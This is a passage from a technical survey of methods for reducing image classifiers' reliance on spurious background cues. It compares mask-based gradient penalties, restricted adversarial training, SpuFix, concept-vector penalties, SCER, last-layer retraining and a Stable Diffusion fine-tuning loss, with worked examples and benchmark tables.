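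The networks were also trained in an unusually simple way, for 15 epochs on images that were only resized and cropped at the centre. This training left out data augmentation, the random crops and other alterations that normally make a network less sensitive to small changes. The ordinary network loses 22.35 points of accuracy when noise covers the background, while the ready-made ResNet-50 in the same paper's benchmark loses only 7.75. The comparison is imperfect because the ready-made network had seen the test images during training, but it suggests that CoRM may partly supply a tolerance for noise that standard training would have provided anyway.

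Singla and colleagues wanted to show that the approach was feasible, not to reach the best possible accuracy, and they call their results preliminary. They left out random crops because they had made the masks for centre-cropped images. They describe two solutions: cropping the image and its mask together, or using the robust network to compute a new mask after each alteration.

An independent test of CoRM would train with ordinary augmentation and evaluate without Gaussian noise or the robust network's masks. Spurious ImageNet is the obvious choice, and the spurious prediction rate on its photographs should fall if CoRM works as intended. Another test would be to paste objects onto new backgrounds, using outlines drawn by people. A useful control would be to train a network with the same amount of noise in randomly chosen regions. If it improved as much as CoRM, the masks would be contributing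 nothing to the gain.

### Penalties that use masks from people

The saliency penalty is a close relative of a loss that Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). A person marks the irrelevant pixels of each training image with a mask $m$, which corresponds to $1-c$ in CoRM. The loss, in the form in which later papers give it, is

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda\,\big\|m \odot \nabla_x f_\theta(x)\big\|^2 + \beta\,\|\theta\|^2 .$$

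Here the gradient explains the prediction by assigning each pixel a degree of importance. The middle term penalises any importance assigned to the marked pixels. The last term is an ordinary penalty on large weights, and it matters a great deal.

*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) reports that a small number of coarse bounding boxes can also reduce reliance on spurious features, so people need not draw precise outlines.

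*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) argues that such gradient penalties are a weak constraint. A gradient describes only how a function changes very close to a training image, and a function can be flat at every training image but still change a lot between them.

Consider a skin-lesion classifier and a coloured patch that appears beside some harmless lesions. Let $s$ be 0 without the patch and 1 with it, and suppose that the patch adds

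$$g(s) = 3s^2 - 2s^3$$

to the classifier's score for "harmless". The slope is $g'(s) = 6s(1-s)$, which is zero at $s = 0$ and at $s = 1$. All training images have one of these two values, so the gradient penalty is zero. Yet adding the patch raises the score by a full point.

Making $g$ smoother would solve this problem. If the slope of $g$ can change at a rate of at most $B$, and $g$ is flat at both ends, then it can rise by at most $B/4$ between them. A small enough $B$ therefore makes the patch harmless. The penalty on large weights smooths $g$, but it also smooths the network's response to the lesion, which may need to be sharp.

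Heo and colleagues make the same point for Gaussian processes, a broad family of random functions. They also trained a small network on two-dimensional data in which only the horizontal coordinate should matter. With the gradient penalty and no smoothing, the class boundary ran vertically past each training point, as it should, but curved between the points. It became straight only with strong smoothing.

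### Attacking the irrelevant pixels

Their remedy is to search for the most damaging change to the irrelevant pixels and train the network to withstand it:

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \alpha \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f_\theta(x + \delta \odot m),\ y\big).$$

This is adversarial training restricted to the region outside the object. In the linear model of Moayeri and colleagues, ordinary adversarial training rewards a network for spreading its weight onto spurious features, because the attacker changes the core ones. The restriction reverses this incentive, because the attacker cannot change the core features and the network can safely rely on them. The limit $\kappa$ can also be large, since the attack leaves the object visible however much it changes the rest of the image. In the patch example, an attack with $\kappa \ge 1$ could add or remove the patch entirely,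 which would reveal the network's reliance on it despite the flat slopes at 0 and 1.

Heo and colleagues approximate the maximum in two ways. The first is a search that takes seven gradient steps. The second, interval bound propagation, replaces each irrelevant pixel value with its whole permitted range and computes, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain every possible output. They recommend the second method only for small networks.

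They also include averaged random noise in their comparison and cite CoRM as an example of it. A simple regression shows why it can fail. Suppose that $D$ irrelevant features each equal the target $y$ exactly, while the one relevant feature equals $y$ plus an error with variance $1/K$. Training adds independent noise with variance 1 to every irrelevant feature. The best combination weights each feature by the inverse of its variance, which gives

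$$w_{\text{irrelevant}} = \frac{1}{D+K} \ \text{ each}, \qquad w_{\text{relevant}} = \frac{K}{D+K}.$$

With $K = 10$, the relevant feature gets 91% of the total weight when there is one irrelevant feature, 50% when there are 10, and 1% when there are 1,000. Averaging many features cancels out their noise, as it does across the pixels of a feeder. The example is exaggerated because real background pixels don't each reveal the label, but images have many of them.

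Their experiment with handwritten digits comes close to this situation. Each image had a digit in one half and a simple cue in the other. The cue revealed the correct label in the training images but pointed to a wrong digit in the test images. Average accuracy was 15.1% with ordinary training, 29.5% with averaged noise, 67.6% with the gradient search, 72.5% with the gradient penalty, and 96.9% with the search and penalty combined.

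The combination in CoRM also did better than either of its parts, which fits this pattern. Singla and colleagues mention that an adversarial change outside the object could replace their random noise, but they did not try it.

### Controlling the gradient around each image

Ghitu, Piratla and Wicker (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the gradient penalty but apply it to the worst nearby image:

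$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\| \le \epsilon} \big\|m \odot \nabla_x f_\theta(x + m \odot \xi)\big\| .$$

In the patch example, the search would move $s$ away from 0 and find the slope of 1.5 at $s = 0.5$, which the original penalty misses. If the slope is small everywhere between $s = 0$ and $s = 1$, the score cannot change much over that range, so this loss depends less on smoothing the whole network.

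Ghitu and colleagues estimate the maximum with random changes, a gradient search, or interval bounds. The interval bounds again work only for smaller networks. The table compares results on Salient ImageNet. Heo and colleagues started from a pretrained ResNet-18 and used only six classes and about 600 images, about 150 of them for testing.

| Study | Training | Accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heo and colleagues | Ordinary | 96.4% | 0.479 |
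| | Gradient penalty | 88.3% | 0.525 |
| | Attack on irrelevant pixels | 93.8% | 0.587 |
| | Attack and gradient penalty | 94.6% | 0.650 |
| Ghitu and colleagues | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0.485 |
| | Gradient penalty | 95.5% | 0.516 |
| | Worst nearby gradient, random changes | 98.2% | 0.624 |
| | Worst nearby gradient, gradient search | 99.1% | 0.685 |

The plain gradient penalty is the least effective correction in both studies, as it was for Singla and colleagues, and here it also lowers accuracy. Methods that account for inputs beyond the training image do clearly better. It is hard to tell from these figures whether the newer loss improves on the attack of Heo and colleagues, because Ghitu and colleagues did not include that attack in their comparison on this dataset.

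All these scores are relative core sensitivities, so they share CoRM's problem of testing with noise and with masks from the robust model. Both studies also used tasks that can be evaluated without this measure. One is recognising diseased plants from laboratory photographs of leaves, in which the background reveals the class. Heo and colleagues replaced the background in the test images with a uniform colour. Accuracy on the worse of the two classes was 54.8% with ordinary training, 64.5% with averaged noise, 68.2% with the gradient penalty and 78.5% with the attack.

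In the skin-lesion task, half of the harmless lesions have a coloured patch beside them, and no cancerous ones do. The worst group is usually the harmless lesions without a patch. Worst-group accuracy was 55.9% with ordinary training, 55.2% with averaged noise and 64.4% with the attack, so averaged noise did not help. Ghitu and colleagues report 51.7% for ordinary training, 63.0% for the gradient penalty and 78.2% for their loss with random changes. The version with random changes was the best on this task, but on the leaves it reached only 66.5%, with a standard deviation of 29 points, and the version with interval bounds was best at 82.3%.

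Heo and colleagues also painted over the patches and retested the networks, which shows directly, without any noise, whether a network still relies on the patch. For the network trained against the gradient search, accuracy on these lesions fell from 99.0% with the patches to 62.2% without them. For the network trained with interval bounds, it fell from 98.5% to 81.6%. These averages have standard deviations of about 17 points, so the difference between the two methods is uncertain. But the 37-point fall shows that a network can be trained against changes to a cue and still depend on it, the possibility that the CoRM experiment leaves open.

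### Suppressing the object as well

Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, argue that penalties meant to remove spurious features are sometimes too strong and suppress causal features too. They study a linear layer whose inputs fall into three groups. Known concepts, such as a bird's beak, are causes of the label that were identified in advance. Unknown concepts are causes that nobody has identified. Shortcuts are merely correlated with the label. The penalties fall mainly on unknown concepts and shortcuts, which the method cannot tell apart.

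Suppose that an unknown concept and a shortcut are perfectly correlated, and that each predicts the label perfectly. A squared penalty of strength $\lambda$ on both weights gives each of them

$$b = \frac{1}{2+\lambda}.$$

Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 lowers both weights from 0.48 to 0.33, so the network uses the shortcut less but also uses the real cause less, by the same proportion. A penalty on absolute values does not even guarantee that the network will use the shortcut less. The penalty is the same however the network divides the weight, so all of it can end up on the shortcut.

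In experiments with synthetic data, Hong and colleagues found that the penalties worked when the shortcut was correlated only with known concepts. When it was correlated with unknown concepts, all the penalties failed except one that weights each feature by its estimated causal effect. They supplied those effects themselves, 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, which effectively identified the shortcut in advance. In a language task where negation words were the shortcut, penalty strengths above 0.01 reduced reliance on those words but also made the predictions worse. A wide range of strengths worked with coloured digits.

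Hong and colleagues did not test CoRM, and they penalise a layer's weights rather than the input gradient, but their argument applies to CoRM by analogy. The core mask corresponds to the known concepts, and any part of the object that the mask misses corresponds to an unknown concept. If the mask covers a hummingbird's head but not its tail, CoRM adds noise to both the tail and the feeder.

Such gaps are common in the core masks. Ghitu and colleagues tested how much mask errors matter by deliberately corrupting the masks of irrelevant pixels. Shrinking these masks had little effect, while enlarging them until they covered some core features did the most damage. A core mask that is too small causes the same error, because the core pixels it misses are treated as irrelevant. Enlarging the core masks for training as well as testing would therefore be safer, though it would also exempt some spurious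 features near the object from the penalty.

Heo and colleagues found direct evidence that the gradient penalty can suppress core features. In the digit experiment, they measured the trained networks' gradients on both halves of the image. The gradient penalty made the network very insensitive to the cue but also weakened its response to the digit. The network trained with interval bounds was more sensitive to the cue in absolute terms, but less sensitive to it relative to the digit.

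With the gradient penalty, accuracy on harmless skin lesions without a patch rose from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancerous lesions fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. The network may have become worse at recognising cancer, or just more likely to classify any lesion without a patch as harmless. Either way, it misses more cancers, so higher worst-group accuracy alone is a poor reason to use it.

The CoRM experiment shows no such drop in clean accuracy, but a model could lose core features without a drop if the object's surroundings made up for them. Singla and colleagues themselves warn that removing spurious features completely may have unintended consequences, and they recommend looking at each class separately.

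Removing only some shortcuts can also make a network rely more on the others, as happened in earlier work cited by Ghitu and colleagues. This is less of a risk for CoRM than for a method that targets a single cue, because CoRM adds noise everywhere outside the mask. But a cue inside the mask, such as the graffiti on a freight car, stays intact, and the network may come to rely on it more.

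## Removing or penalising spurious directions in feature space

Spurious cues on the object itself, such as graffiti on a freight car, need a correction in feature space instead of a mask. The neural PCA components of Neuhaus and colleagues provide directions for this correction, and $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ gives each component's contribution to the class score.

### Subtracting the positive part

One use for these numbers would be to clean the training data. Sorting a class's images by $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ would bring those with feeders to the top, and one could then discard them or give them less weight. Neuhaus and colleagues decided against this because it would still take a lot of manual labelling. Their method, SpuFix, changes the class score directly:

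$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\, 0\},$$

where $S_k$ is the set of components that the labellers marked as spurious for class $k$. SpuFix edits a trained model. It is not a training loss, and it leaves all the network's weights as they were.

In the earlier two-neuron example, an image scored 3 points above the class average, with contributions of 3.08 and −0.08 from its two components. If the first component is spurious, SpuFix subtracts 3.08, which leaves the image 0.08 points below the average. If only the second is spurious, SpuFix leaves the score unchanged because that component's contribution is negative.

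Neuhaus and colleagues justify keeping negative contributions only by calling them "semantically different". They probably mean that a large positive value indicates a feeder, but a negative value doesn't indicate any one thing. The features are centred on the class average, so a picture of a car can have a negative value because it contains less red plastic than the average hummingbird picture. Removing the negative value would raise the car's score for "hummingbird".

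However, keeping it means that a hummingbird without a feeder may still score lower than one with an average amount of feeder in the picture. SpuFix therefore mainly corrects false predictions of the class and does little to help the model recognise class objects that appear without their usual surroundings.

### Transferring the correction to another classifier

To correct another network, one needs a direction in its own feature space that matches the robust network's component $v_l$. Both networks can process the same training images, which makes it possible to find one. Let $\tilde\psi_k(x)$ be the other network's class-weighted features and $\bar{\tilde\psi}_k$ their average over the training images $I_k$ of class $k$. Neuhaus and colleagues look for the unit vector $b$ along which these features vary most closely with the robust network's $\alpha_l^{(k)}$:

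$$b_l^{(k)} = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{\|b\|_2 = 1} \sum_{x \in I_k} \big\langle b,\ \tilde\psi_k(x) - \bar{\tilde\psi}_k \big\rangle\, \alpha_l^{(k)}(x).$$

Since $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ averages zero over the class, the sum is the covariance of the two quantities, multiplied by the number of images. To solve the problem, move $b$ outside the sum, which becomes $\langle b, u_l \rangle$ with

$$u_l = \sum_{x \in I_k} \big(\tilde\psi_k(x) - \bar{\tilde\psi}_k\big)\,\alpha_l^{(k)}(x).$$

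The inner product of a unit vector with $u_l$ is largest when the two point in the same direction, so $b_l^{(k)} = u_l / \|u_l\|_2$. Computing this requires no training or new labels. If the other network is the robust network itself, the formula returns the original component, up to its arbitrary sign.

The matched directions of a class may not be orthogonal, so measuring each one separately can count the same contribution twice. Suppose $b_1 = (1, 0)$, $b_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and an image has the centred features $(3, 0)$. Its inner products with the two directions are 3 and 1.8. The entries of $b_1$ add up to 1 and those of $b_2$ to 1.4, so the separate contributions would be $3 \times 1 = 3$ and $1.8 \times 1.4 = 2.52$. If SpuFix measured them separately, it would subtract 5.52 from the score, although the features add only 3.

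Neuhaus and colleagues avoid this by finding the combination of all the directions that comes closest to the image's features. With the directions as the columns of a matrix $B$, the least-squares coefficients are

$$P^{(k)}(x) = (B^{\top}B)^{-1}B^{\top}\big(\tilde\psi_k(x) - \bar{\tilde\psi}_k\big),$$

and the corrected score is

$$\tilde f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = \tilde f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\big\{\langle \mathbf{1}, b_l^{(k)}\rangle\, P_l^{(k)}(x),\ 0\big\}.$$

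In the example, the coefficients are 3 and 0, so SpuFix subtracts exactly 3.

### Scores before and after

The table shows ImageNet accuracy and mAUC before and after the correction. mAUC is the average spurious score on the Spurious ImageNet photographs, and a perfect score is 1. The last column gives the fraction of the gap between the original mAUC and 1 that the correction closes.

| Classifier | Accuracy | mAUC | Distance removed |
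|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 of Neuhaus and colleagues | 57.4% → 56.8% | 0.630 → 0.763 | 36% |
| Robust ResNet-50 of Singla and Feizi | 57.9% → 57.2% | 0.651 → 0.764 | 32% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 81.2% → 81.2% | 0.851 → 0.860 | 6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% → 84.8% | 0.803 → 0.819 | 8% |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% → 87.1% | 0.882 → 0.907 | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-L, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 87.0% → 87.0% | 0.910 → 0.913 | 3% |
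| EVA-G | 89.8% → 89.8% | 0.919 → 0.925 | 7% |

On the robust network where the directions were found, AUC rose for 95 of the 100 classes, and for 49 of them by at least 0.1. For "flagpole" it rose from 0.279 to 0.819. Among the other classifiers with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, all but one improved, though usually by 0.02 or less. (The exception, an EfficientNet-B5, stayed at 0.924.)

Neuhaus and colleagues regard the robust network's 0.6-point loss of accuracy as rather positive. In classes such as "puck" and "balance beam", the object is often outside the cropped test image, so a network could label those images correctly only by using the surroundings. This is a fair point if the goal is to recognise pucks, but less so if the goal is only to label similar photographs correctly.

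### Why the robust network gains most

Part of the difference comes from the starting point, since a network with an mAUC of 0.630 has more room to improve than one at 0.919. But the correction also closes a larger share of the gap to a perfect mAUC on the robust networks.

Another reason is that the correction is exact only in the original network, where $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ is part of the class score. Another network may spread its response to feeders over many directions, but SpuFix finds only one direction for each component. SpuFix also can't remove a cue that the other network uses but the robust network does not.

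But transfer alone does not explain the gap. Singla and Feizi's robust network also uses transferred directions, and it gains 0.113, nearly as much as the original's 0.133. The ordinary ResNet-50 has the same architecture as both but gains only 0.009. A plausible explanation, which nobody has tested directly, is that robust networks represent these cues similarly and rely on them heavily, so a single direction captures much of the effect.

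The benchmark is also biased towards SpuFix, because Neuhaus and colleagues selected its photographs by their value of $\alpha_l^{(k)}$, the quantity that SpuFix subtracts from the robust network's score. As a check, they applied SpuFix to the thirty pictures they had collected without using any model. The cue led the robust network to label 21 of them "hummingbird", "gondola" or "flagpole" before the correction and 7 afterwards. The effect on the robust network is therefore real, though the sample is small and covers only three classes.

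Neuhaus and colleagues recommend SpuFix for any ImageNet model. For strong modern classifiers, it is worth using because it has almost no downside, but it does not solve the problem. It raises EVA-G's score from 0.919 to 0.925, which leaves most of the model's errors in ranking the images.

### From a correction to a training loss

The same directions could also enter a loss. The two penalties below are constructions that show how this might work, and Neuhaus and colleagues did not train a network with either of them. The first penalises what SpuFix subtracts:

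$$R_{+}(\theta) = \sum_k \sum_{l \in S_k} \frac{1}{|I_k|}\sum_{x \in I_k} \max\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x;\theta),\, 0\}.$$

If the component with a contribution of 3.08 is spurious, that image adds 3.08 to the inner sum. Training can lower the penalty by making the classifier respond less to the feeder, but the bird must then provide enough evidence to keep the classification loss low. SpuFix doesn't train the network to rely more on the bird, because it acts only after training.

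The second penalises the gradient of the class score along the spurious direction. This has to use the plain penultimate features $\phi$. With respect to the class-weighted features, the gradient of the score is always a vector of ones, so its slope along $v_l$ is a constant that training cannot change. With respect to $\phi$, the gradient is the weight vector $w_k$. One could find a direction $h_l$ in $\phi$ with the same covariance formula as before and use

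$$R_{\nabla}(\theta) = \sum_k \sum_{l \in S_k} \big(w_k^{\top} h_l\big)^2 .$$

This is an ordinary squared penalty on the final layer's weights, applied only along the spurious directions.

The penalty's effect depends on how well $h_l$ isolates the cue. The earlier network has features for a long bill, red plastic and open water, with weights $(2,\ 1.5,\ -1)$ for "hummingbird". If the direction is exactly red plastic, $(0, 1, 0)$, the penalty is $1.5^2 = 2.25$ and reduces only the weight on plastic. But birds at feeders may also show their bills more clearly, and the covariance formula would then give a direction that mixes the two features, such as $(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$. The penalty becomes $2.4^2 = 5.76$, and its gradient with respect to the weights is $(2.88,\ 3.84,\ 0)$, so it also reduces the weight on the bill, a core feature.

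Both penalties can also fail if the feature extractor is still training, because the network can move its response to feeders into a direction that the penalty doesn't cover. Preventing this would require freezing the extractor or recomputing the directions as it trains.

### Gradient penalties along concept vectors

A tested loss of the second kind comes from Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, though their directions do not come from a robust classifier. They start with images that people have labelled as containing the cue or not, and compute a *concept activation vector*, a direction that represents the cue inside the network. Let $a(x)$ be the activations at a chosen layer and $\tilde f$ the rest of the network, from that layer to the output. Their method, RR-ClArC, fine-tunes the network with the additional loss

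$$L_{\text{RR}}(x) = \big(\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x)) \cdot h\big)^2 ,$$

which is large when a small step along the cue's direction $h$ changes the output. They freeze all layers up to the chosen one, so that $h$ keeps its meaning.

Their direction uses nearly the same formula as the transfer of SpuFix:

$$h = \sum_{x} \big(a(x) - \bar a\big)\big(t(x) - \bar t\,\big),$$

where $t(x)$ is 1 if the image contains the cue and 0 otherwise, and $\bar a$ and $\bar t$ are averages. SpuFix uses the robust network's $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ in place of the human label $t$.

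The more common choice is to train a linear classifier to separate images with and without the cue and use its weight vector as the direction, but this vector can point the wrong way. Suppose an image has two features, $a = (t + n,\ n)$, where $t$ is 1 if the cue is present and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is random noise. The best separator subtracts the second feature from the first to cancel the noise, so its weight vector points along $(1, -1)$. But the cue only moves the features along $(1, 0)$, which is the direction the covariance formula finds.

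Dreyer and colleagues tested this by inserting cues into images and measuring how the activations of a VGG-16 network changed. The covariance direction had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the average change, while the directions from linear classifiers and regressions had similarities below 0.6. This supports the formula behind SpuFix's transfer, at least for cues that researchers can add to an image without changing anything else.

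They then trained classifiers on four tasks, each with a spurious cue. Three cues were artificial: brighter X-rays when estimating bone age, a hidden message in the pixels of skin-lesion images, and a timestamp on ImageNet pictures of tench, a fish. The fourth occurs naturally in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which people with visible collars are less often blond. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images and on images with the cue. The input-gradient penalty comes from *Right for the Right Reasons*.

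| Task | Ordinary: clean / cue | Input-gradient penalty: clean / cue | RR-ClArC: clean / cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 75.1% / 46.3% | 74.5% / 47.9% | 71.1% / 74.2% |
| Skin lesions | 81.8% / 56.8% | 78.7% / 61.1% | 78.5% / 71.2% |
| ImageNet timestamp | 66.7% / 52.9% | 66.4% / 59.1% | 66.5% / 64.0% |
| CelebA collar | 96.8% / 58.3% | 95.5% / 74.7% | 95.8% / 75.3% |

RR-ClArC helps most with brightness and the hidden message, which affect the whole image rather than a region that could be masked. For the collar, it is hardly better than a pixel penalty.

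Dreyer and colleagues' method lowers the ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 4.0 points on bone age and an EfficientNet-B0's by 5.5 points on skin lesions, though they say it does not significantly harm clean accuracy. They expect some loss because the cue's direction may overlap with useful features, as in the example with the hummingbird's bill. The timestamp test also exaggerates the cue. Besides stamping half the tench pictures, they stamped 0.1% of all images and relabelled them "tench" to make the networks more sensitive to the timestamp.

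They also compared RR-ClArC with P-ClArC, a correction that needs no fine-tuning. P-ClArC moves each image's activations along $h$ until they match the average for images without the cue. Like SpuFix, it edits a trained model, but it changes the activations that all classes share. In the ImageNet test, it reduced accuracy for classes such as "digital clock", for which printed numbers are a relevant cue. On skin lesions, it reduced the EfficientNet's clean accuracy from 84.2% to 19.7%.

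SpuFix avoids this kind of damage by lowering the score of one class at a time. RR-ClArC can also restrict its penalty to the output for a single class, which preserves accuracy on digital clocks.

### SCER

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, designed their loss, SCER, to improve worst-group accuracy, which is a classifier's lowest accuracy on any combination of class and cue. Dreyer and colleagues did not report this measure. SCER requires a class label $y$ and a cue label $d$ (such as land or water) for every training image.

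Let $\mu^{(y,d)}$ be the average penultimate features of one such group. Differences between groups with the same class but different cues give a spurious direction $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$, and differences between classes with the same cue give a core direction $\Delta_{\text{core}}$. SCER measures how far the final layer's weight vectors $w_1, \dots, w_m$ align with each direction. After a factor cancels, the spurious term is

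$$L_{\text{spur}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{w_j^{\top}\Delta_{\text{spur}}}{\sqrt{w_j^{\top}\Sigma\, w_j}} ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. The denominator is the standard deviation of the score for class $j$, so each term measures how many standard deviations the cue shifts that score. The core term has the same form, and the full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{worst}} + \lambda_{\text{spur}} L_{\text{spur}} - \lambda_{\text{core}} L_{\text{core}} .$$

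Here $L_{\text{worst}}$ is the loss of GroupDRO, an earlier method that gives more weight to groups with a high loss.

Park and colleagues motivate this with a theorem for two classes and two cues, in which each group's features are Gaussian with the same covariance and some groups are almost absent from training. If the cue shifts the score by $s$ standard deviations and the class shifts it by $c$, the worst-group error is usually $\Phi\big((s - c)/2\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With $c = 3$ and $s = 1$, the error is about 16%, and reducing $s$ to 0 lowers it to about 7%.

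The printed loss takes the absolute value of every entry of the group differences, while the theorem keeps the signs. Suppose a water background raises one feature by 1 and lowers another by 1. The true direction is $(1, -1)$, but the loss uses $(1, 1)$. A weight vector of $(1, -1)$ relies entirely on the background but gets no penalty.

The experiments also leave some doubt about whether the spurious term helps. On CelebA, with gender as the cue for blond hair, raising $\lambda_{\text{spur}}$ from 0 to 1, with the core term kept, slightly lowered worst-group accuracy from 91.0% to 90.7%. The same change raised it from 71.6% to 72.8% on coloured digits. SCER's clearest advantage was on coloured digits with one group missing from training, where it reached 59.6%, against 44.1% for GroupDRO.

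A robust classifier could in principle supply the cue labels, for example by splitting a class's images into those with high and low values of $\alpha_l^{(k)}$. Park and colleagues did not try this, but they replaced the true cue labels with groups inferred by another method. Average accuracy on coloured digits was 72.6% when over 95% of the inferred labels were correct, and 65.1% when about 70% were.

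### Retraining only the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting, a much simpler method, does about as well on some of these benchmarks. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network in the ordinary way, discard its final layer, and fit a new one on a small held-out set in which all groups are equally large. The method doesn't need to identify a spurious direction, because the spurious cue no longer predicts the class in balanced data, so relying on it does little to reduce the new layer's training loss.

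The method works only if the network has learned the core features despite relying on the spurious cue. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds with backgrounds that matched the type of bird in every training image. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The networks had learned to recognise the birds, but their final layers gave the background too much weight.

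They tested images that combined a handwritten digit, which served as the cue, with a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit predicted the class perfectly, even a new final layer could not identify the vehicle well from the features. SpuFix has a similar limit, since subtracting the contribution of ice hockey players from the score for "puck" does not teach a network to recognise a puck.

In their main experiments, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Mean accuracy fell by about 4 points on both. The table gives worst-group accuracies from a later comparison by Park and colleagues, which also includes MetaShift. In MetaShift, the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the spurious cue is whether the background is indoors or outdoors.

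| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 62.6% | 82.6% | 30.9% |
| GroupDRO | 78.6% | 89.0% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 91.0% | 90.4% | 85.4% | 67.3% |
| SCER | 91.2% | 91.4% | 86.7% | 73.6% |

SCER beats last-layer retraining by 0.2 points on Waterbirds, which is within the reported variation of 0.2 to 0.3 points, and by only 1 point on CelebA. SCER also uses cue labels for the whole training set, while retraining needs them only for the held-out images. SCER's large lead over GroupDRO on Waterbirds mostly disappears with better tuning. In a separate comparison, GroupDRO with early stopping reached 90.7% and SCER reached 91.7%.

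*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) finds that retraining on held-out images works mainly because the held-out set has better group balance than the training data. When the held-out set is equally unbalanced, retraining helps much less. The paper also considers whether retraining helps because the network has not already fitted the held-out images, which might lead the new layer to ignore the spurious cue, but finds that group balance matters more.

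This makes the method hard to apply to the hummingbird feeders in ImageNet. A balanced set would need images of hummingbirds without feeders, which are easy to find, and of feeders without hummingbirds, which ImageNet hardly contains. Spurious ImageNet has such feeder images, but a model trained on them could no longer be fairly tested on that dataset. The robust network's components could help find more of them in other datasets, as they did for Neuhaus and colleagues in OpenImages, but people would still have to check that no hummingbird is present.

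## The spurious feature similarity loss and the images it generates

Photographs that show a spurious feature without the class object are hard to find. Neuhaus and colleagues searched millions of pictures to find 75 per class. An image generator could produce any number of such images, so MaungMaung and colleagues fine-tuned one using a loss that compares images by their class-weighted features in a robust classifier.

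### Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion

The generator is Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model that turns text into images. In training, a diffusion model receives images with random noise added and learns to predict that noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the noise it predicts at each step.

Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, the latent $z$, which a decoder turns back into pixels. A text encoder $\tau$ converts the prompt $y$ into vectors that guide the noise predictor $\epsilon_\theta$. The training loss is

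$$L_{\text{LDM}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\|^2\big],$$

where $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $t$ is the noise level and $z_t$ is the noisy latent.

The DreamBooth method teaches such a model a new subject from a few pictures. The user pairs the pictures with a prompt that contains a made-up identifier, such as "a photo of [V] flower", and continues training with the same loss. Training on so few pictures could easily overwrite what the model knows about flowers in general. To prevent this, DreamBooth also trains on images that the original model generated from the plain prompt "a photo of flower". The loss on these images, called the prior preservation loss $L_{\text{PPL}}$, has the same form as $L_{\text{LDM}}$.

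In this example the ImageNet class is "hummingbird", but the prompt's noun names the spurious feature. The reference pictures show flowers or feeders that classifiers mistake for hummingbirds, and the plain prompt produces ordinary flowers. MaungMaung and colleagues also fine-tuned models for freight cars (with graffiti as the spurious feature), fireboats (water jets), gondolas (buildings), flagpoles (flags) and koalas (trees).

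Training for each class used six reference images from Spurious ImageNet and ran for 800 steps with one image per step, so the model processed each image about 133 times. It updated the text encoder together with the noise predictor, whereas standard DreamBooth keeps the text encoder fixed.

### The similarity term

Let $x$ be a reference image and $x'$ an image from the plain prompt. MaungMaung and colleagues add the cosine similarity of their class-weighted features $\psi_k$, the robust network's penultimate features multiplied by its weights for class $k$:

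$$L_{\text{SFSL}} = \frac{\psi_k(x)\cdot\psi_k(x')}{\|\psi_k(x)\|\,\|\psi_k(x')\|} .$$

The full objective is

$$L = L_{\text{LDM}} + \lambda L_{\text{PPL}} + \kappa L_{\text{SFSL}},$$

and both weights are 1 in the main experiment. Training minimises this sum, so the new term pushes the two kinds of image apart. It is meant to teach the generator what distinguishes a flower that triggers "hummingbird" from one that does not.

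MaungMaung and colleagues base the loss term on their observation that a class's spurious images have very similar class-weighted features. That observation would more naturally support a loss that pulls new images towards the references. Pushing ordinary flowers away from the references is a less direct way to get misleading images, as a small example shows.

Suppose the robust network has three features, which respond to red petals, green leaves and blue sky. A reference image has $\psi = (6, 1, 0)$ and an ordinary flower has $\psi = (2, 4, 0)$, so their cosine similarity is $16/(\sqrt{37}\,\sqrt{20}) \approx 0.59$. An image with $\psi = (0.6, 0.1, 0)$ has the same similarity to the ordinary flower, although it adds only 0.7 to the hummingbird score, while the reference image adds 7. A picture of empty sky with $\psi = (0, 0, -5)$ has a similarity of 0, which gives a lower loss, but it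 lowers the hummingbird score. Only $L_{\text{LDM}}$, which trains the generator to reproduce the reference images, steers the generator away from such images.

A more basic problem is also present in the printed formula, because nothing in $L_{\text{SFSL}}$ depends on the parameters that training adjusts. The reference $x$ is a photograph, the original model generated $x'$ before fine-tuning, and the robust network's weights are fixed. The gradient of $L_{\text{SFSL}}$ is therefore zero, and $\kappa$ cannot affect the result.

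The experiments presumably used a different version. One possibility is to estimate the clean latent from the noise prediction,

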